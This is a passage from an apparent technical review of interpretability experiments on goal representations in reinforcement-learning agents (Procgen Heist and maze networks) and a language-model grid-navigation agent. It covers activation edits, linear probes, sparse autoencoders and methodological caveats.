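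This has the same effect as changing the constant b by an equal amount everywhere on the screen, except near the edges. If a ReLU comes first, the edit instead moves the ReLU's threshold, again equally everywhere. The added number therefore contains no information about where the green key is, which the agent has to get from the picture. In the debate about channel 55, a commenter wanted an edit that changed what an agent pursues rather than where it believes the object is. The uniform shift comes closer to this than anything in the maze network.

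If the green key was always in the same arm, a shift that simply made the agent turn toward that arm would also produce 94%. The objects' positions within the arms varied between trials, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Moving the objects between arms, as the author did in a later experiment, would test it.

The thesis suggests that the shift works by imitating a later stage of the game. Average activations are strongly negative at the start of a level and rise as the agent collects objects, so raising them all may put the network in the state it normally reaches after the agent takes the blue key. If so, progressively larger shifts should lead the agent to the green key, then the red key, then the gem. However, the agent went to the red key after a negative shift in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a. The author is unsure why lowering the activations leads to the red key, and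 acknowledges that it is hard to predict which value will lead to which object.

A direct test would be to erase the blue key from the picture, which actually puts the network at the next stage, and record the activations. If adding 4.8 imitates that stage, the shifted activations should be closer to the recorded ones than the original activations were, and the agent should make similar moves from every square in both cases.

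### Setting regions to zero

In channel 18 of conv4a, strongly negative activations followed the corridors that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around that object jumped to nearly zero. The channel's average rose from −12.6 at the start of one episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. The thesis calls this spatial gating.

To test it, the author set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross and left the fourth alone. The maze did not change, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm in every test. After the author shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, so the edit acts on places and not on particular objects.

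Zeroing only 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of a region every time. This set came from backward elimination, which starts with all the channels and drops those that aren't needed for the effect. Leaving a single channel out of the set could lower the success rate by up to 25%. The result shows that zeroing these channels together is sufficient, but not that the other 19 do nothing. Dropping channels in a different order might have produced a different set.

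The thesis describes the negative values in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says that they suppress objectives the agent should leave for later, and also that they mark places worth visiting. If they only suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have made the agent more likely to go to it. The agent became less likely to go, so the second description fits the experiment better.

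Perfect redirection also doesn't show that the edit changed a goal. When Mini and colleagues subtracted a cheese vector, the maze mouse mostly behaved as if the cheese were not there. Zeroing three arms could likewise hide their contents, leaving the agent with one object to collect. The author could check this as the maze researchers did, by comparing the edited agent's moves with its moves when the three objects are removed from the image.

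### Reading the target and the direction

The author trained linear probes on each layer to predict the current target and the direction in which the agent should move.

| Layer | Accuracy for direction | Accuracy for target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

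The thesis concludes that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers, fc1 to fc3, turn it into a direction of travel. The target figures fit this account well, but the direction figures fit it less well because the convolutional layer conv3a did slightly better than fc1 and only 3.7 points worse than fc2.

The lowest accuracies probably reflect limits of the probes rather than information missing from the network. In conv1a, the probe for the whole layer was no better than chance, yet individual channels there detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. Every later layer gets its information through conv1a, so the target must be recoverable from it. The same problem appears at fc3, which the thesis describes as the point where the information is compressed into the final move probabilities and value estimates. A good probe should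 easily read the agent's direction there.

A probe's high accuracy in predicting the target also needs to be compared with a baseline. In Heist, the next target is the first key still in the picture, or the gem if no keys are left. A probe can therefore predict the target from which objects remain, even if the network has no separate representation of a goal.

*Searching for Goals* included the missing comparison. It trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft, and used linear probes to look for the agent's current goal. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, so their accuracy was not evidence that the agent represented its goals explicitly. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors also did not make the agent pursue other goals.

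Changing the agent's weights did change its behavior. The author retrained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as killing cows, and copied the weights that had changed most back into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original do as well as the retrained copies. Those weights might evaluate moves according to a goal, or they might just strengthen a habit. Craftax has no single correct route to compare the agent's moves against, which makes it harder to tell planned pursuit of a goal from a collection of habits.

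### Shared channels and separate ones

In the 2023 maze network, eleven channels tracked the cheese. In the Heist network, the same channels responded to all the objects, at levels that depended on the object. The thesis suggests that networks with one goal and networks with several may represent goals differently.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the maze network had only one object to track. When cheese is the only target, a channel that tracks only cheese looks the same as one that would track any target. Colognese's probes located a red gem poorly in a cheese-seeking network, but that network had not been trained to seek gems. If it had been trained to seek both, channel 55 might have marked both.

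The author also tested whether the Heist network has a separate code for each object, mixed together across its channels. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, as they did for the connections in the maze transformers, so the author trained five on each of two layers. The autoencoders reproduced the activations almost perfectly, and the agent played about as well with their output as with its own activations. But their features changed level from object to object in the same way that the channels did. This is evidence against separate codes, though an autoencoder of a different size might still find them.

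The networks also differ in several other ways that could matter.

| | Maze network, 2023 | Heist network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 15 | 5 |
| Channels in the main layer studied | 128 | 32 |
| Training levels | 100,000 | Unlimited |
| Training steps | 200 million | About 800 million |
| Objects to pursue | 1 | Up to 4, in a fixed order |

A network with 32 channels may be more likely to share them than one with 128. A researcher could train both architectures on both games to test whether the sharing is due to the size of the network or the number of goals. If the small network developed dedicated cheese channels in Maze and the large one shared its channels in Heist, the number of goals would be the better explanation.

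Repeated training runs would also be needed, because most of the Heist results come from one saved copy of one network. The spatial gating appeared in other copies from the same training run, but the roles of individual channels changed from copy to copy. The list of 13 channels may therefore be specific to one point in training.

### Edits outside the normal range

The thesis also describes attempts to redirect the Heist agent by changing one activation in one channel. In a maze with an object at the end of each fork, different values sent the agent to different objects. But most of the successful values were far above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The thesis therefore treats these edits as evidence of what the weights can be made to do, not of how the network normally chooses a target. It relies more on the zeroing experiments, because zero is a value that the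 channels often take.

However, an edit can be unnatural even when it keeps a channel within its normal range. A channel may often be zero near the end of a level, after the agent has collected the keys, but zero is unusual in a region where the key is still in the image and other channels still respond to it.

The caveat almost certainly applies to the edit that set one activation in the maze network's channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the usual value at the cheese (about 0.6). The cheese produces a peak at one or a few of the channel's 256 positions, so even the 99.9th percentile of the channel's activations should be close to an ordinary peak. If each maze had a single peak, about a quarter of the peaks would exceed that percentile. The edited value should be well above it.

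The total signal is less extreme than the single value. Real cheese raises a small cluster of activations, and nine activations of 0.6 add up to 5.4. A later layer that sums over a neighborhood might therefore receive a signal not much stronger than real cheese produces. Layers that respond to each position separately would still receive an abnormal input.

The other experiments on the maze network suggest that redirection does not depend on extreme values. The edit to all eleven channels used +1.0, less than twice channel 55's usual peak, and scored higher on shortest paths than the +5.5 edit. The swaps between mazes used only values the network itself had produced, and in some mazes they turned the mouse toward the new cheese position. The caveat is therefore more serious for claims about channel 55 alone than for the claim that the cheese-tracking channels help set the destination.

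A researcher could settle the remaining question by raising the edit to channel 55 in small steps from 0 to 5.5 and scoring the mouse at each step. If the score began to rise at around 0.6, larger values would only strengthen a normal effect. If the score did not rise until the value was several times higher, the edit would probably work differently from real cheese.

Larger feature values do not always work better. Spies and colleagues usually switched a connection on by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed for it. Using a fixed value of 10 for every feature was mostly less effective. In one of their models, a typical connection feature peaked at about 4.7, less than half that value.

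### Newer agents and optimal routes

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a new method for training agents to reach any given position with an older one. With both methods, the agent learns an internal measure of the distance to the goal. In a U-shaped maze, the study used exact shortest paths on a grid to find the cases where moving straight toward the goal was the wrong first move. The learned distance pointed to a correct first move in 70.9% of these cases for the new method and 64.7% for the older one.

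Choosing cases where path distance and straight-line distance disagree avoids the correlation that made the 2023 regressions hard to interpret. But the test only examines the learned distances, and an agent's movements might not match them.

Other recent work measures only which object an agent reaches. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to seek colored shapes in 8×8 mazes, some of them on two different goals in succession. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first, with 100 episodes per pair. The agents lost 0.1 reward for every ordinary step and received 1 for reaching the goal, so ten extra steps canceled out the goal's reward. These agents therefore had a much stronger incentive to take short routes than the Procgen agents did.

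Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. In the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, this prediction was correct for 89.7% of the held-out pairs. An agent's preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even between objects it had never seen together. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Shape influenced the agents more than color did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had seemed to follow color, so the preferences of an agent trained on one set of objects do not reliably predict those of another agent.

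In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored an agent's routes and also searched inside its network. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave it a grid written as text and asked it to walk to a goal one move at a time. The A* algorithm found the optimal moves. A move counted as correct if it lay on any shortest path, so the score also works in grids with loops.

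This score depends on the squares the agent visits, unlike normalized path probability, which uses the moves along the ideal route. An agent that steps back and forth between two squares of a corridor therefore scores 50% without getting closer to the goal, because every second move is correct. Arghal and colleagues limited this effect by stopping each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest path.

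The model chose correctly every time in open grids and 66.6% of the time in the densest ones, which had no loops. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A maze agent that tends to go to the top-right corner would probably fail this test, because it would still head there after a reflection had moved the cheese.

Like the Heist agent, the language model tended to move toward keys it did not need. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its incorrect moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that keys are usually worth collecting in games.

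They also asked whether a wrong move might be correct for the grid as the model represented it. They trained a probe to decode each square from the activations and computed the optimal moves on the decoded grid.

| Density of walls | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded grid | Wrong moves that are correct on the decoded grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
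| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (no loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over all conditions, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been correct on the decoded grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these moves must match the decoded grid by chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid, so a random mistake has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. The lowest percentage comes from the loop-free grids, where the real maze allows only one correct move per square. Repeating the calculation with maps decoded from other grids would show how many matches to expect by chance.

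The decoded grid also predicted the model's moves slightly less accurately than the real grid did, averaging 82.5% compared with 86.9%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe, which often placed the agent or the goal a square or two from its true position. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded grids matched more moves than the real grid did. Part of that improvement is automatic, because more candidates make more moves count as correct.

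Finally, they replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere, much as Mini and colleagues had done with mazes. Replacing them at a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, at either the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the answer. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens in every layer, so the model may have recovered the original position from text that the smaller edits left unchanged.
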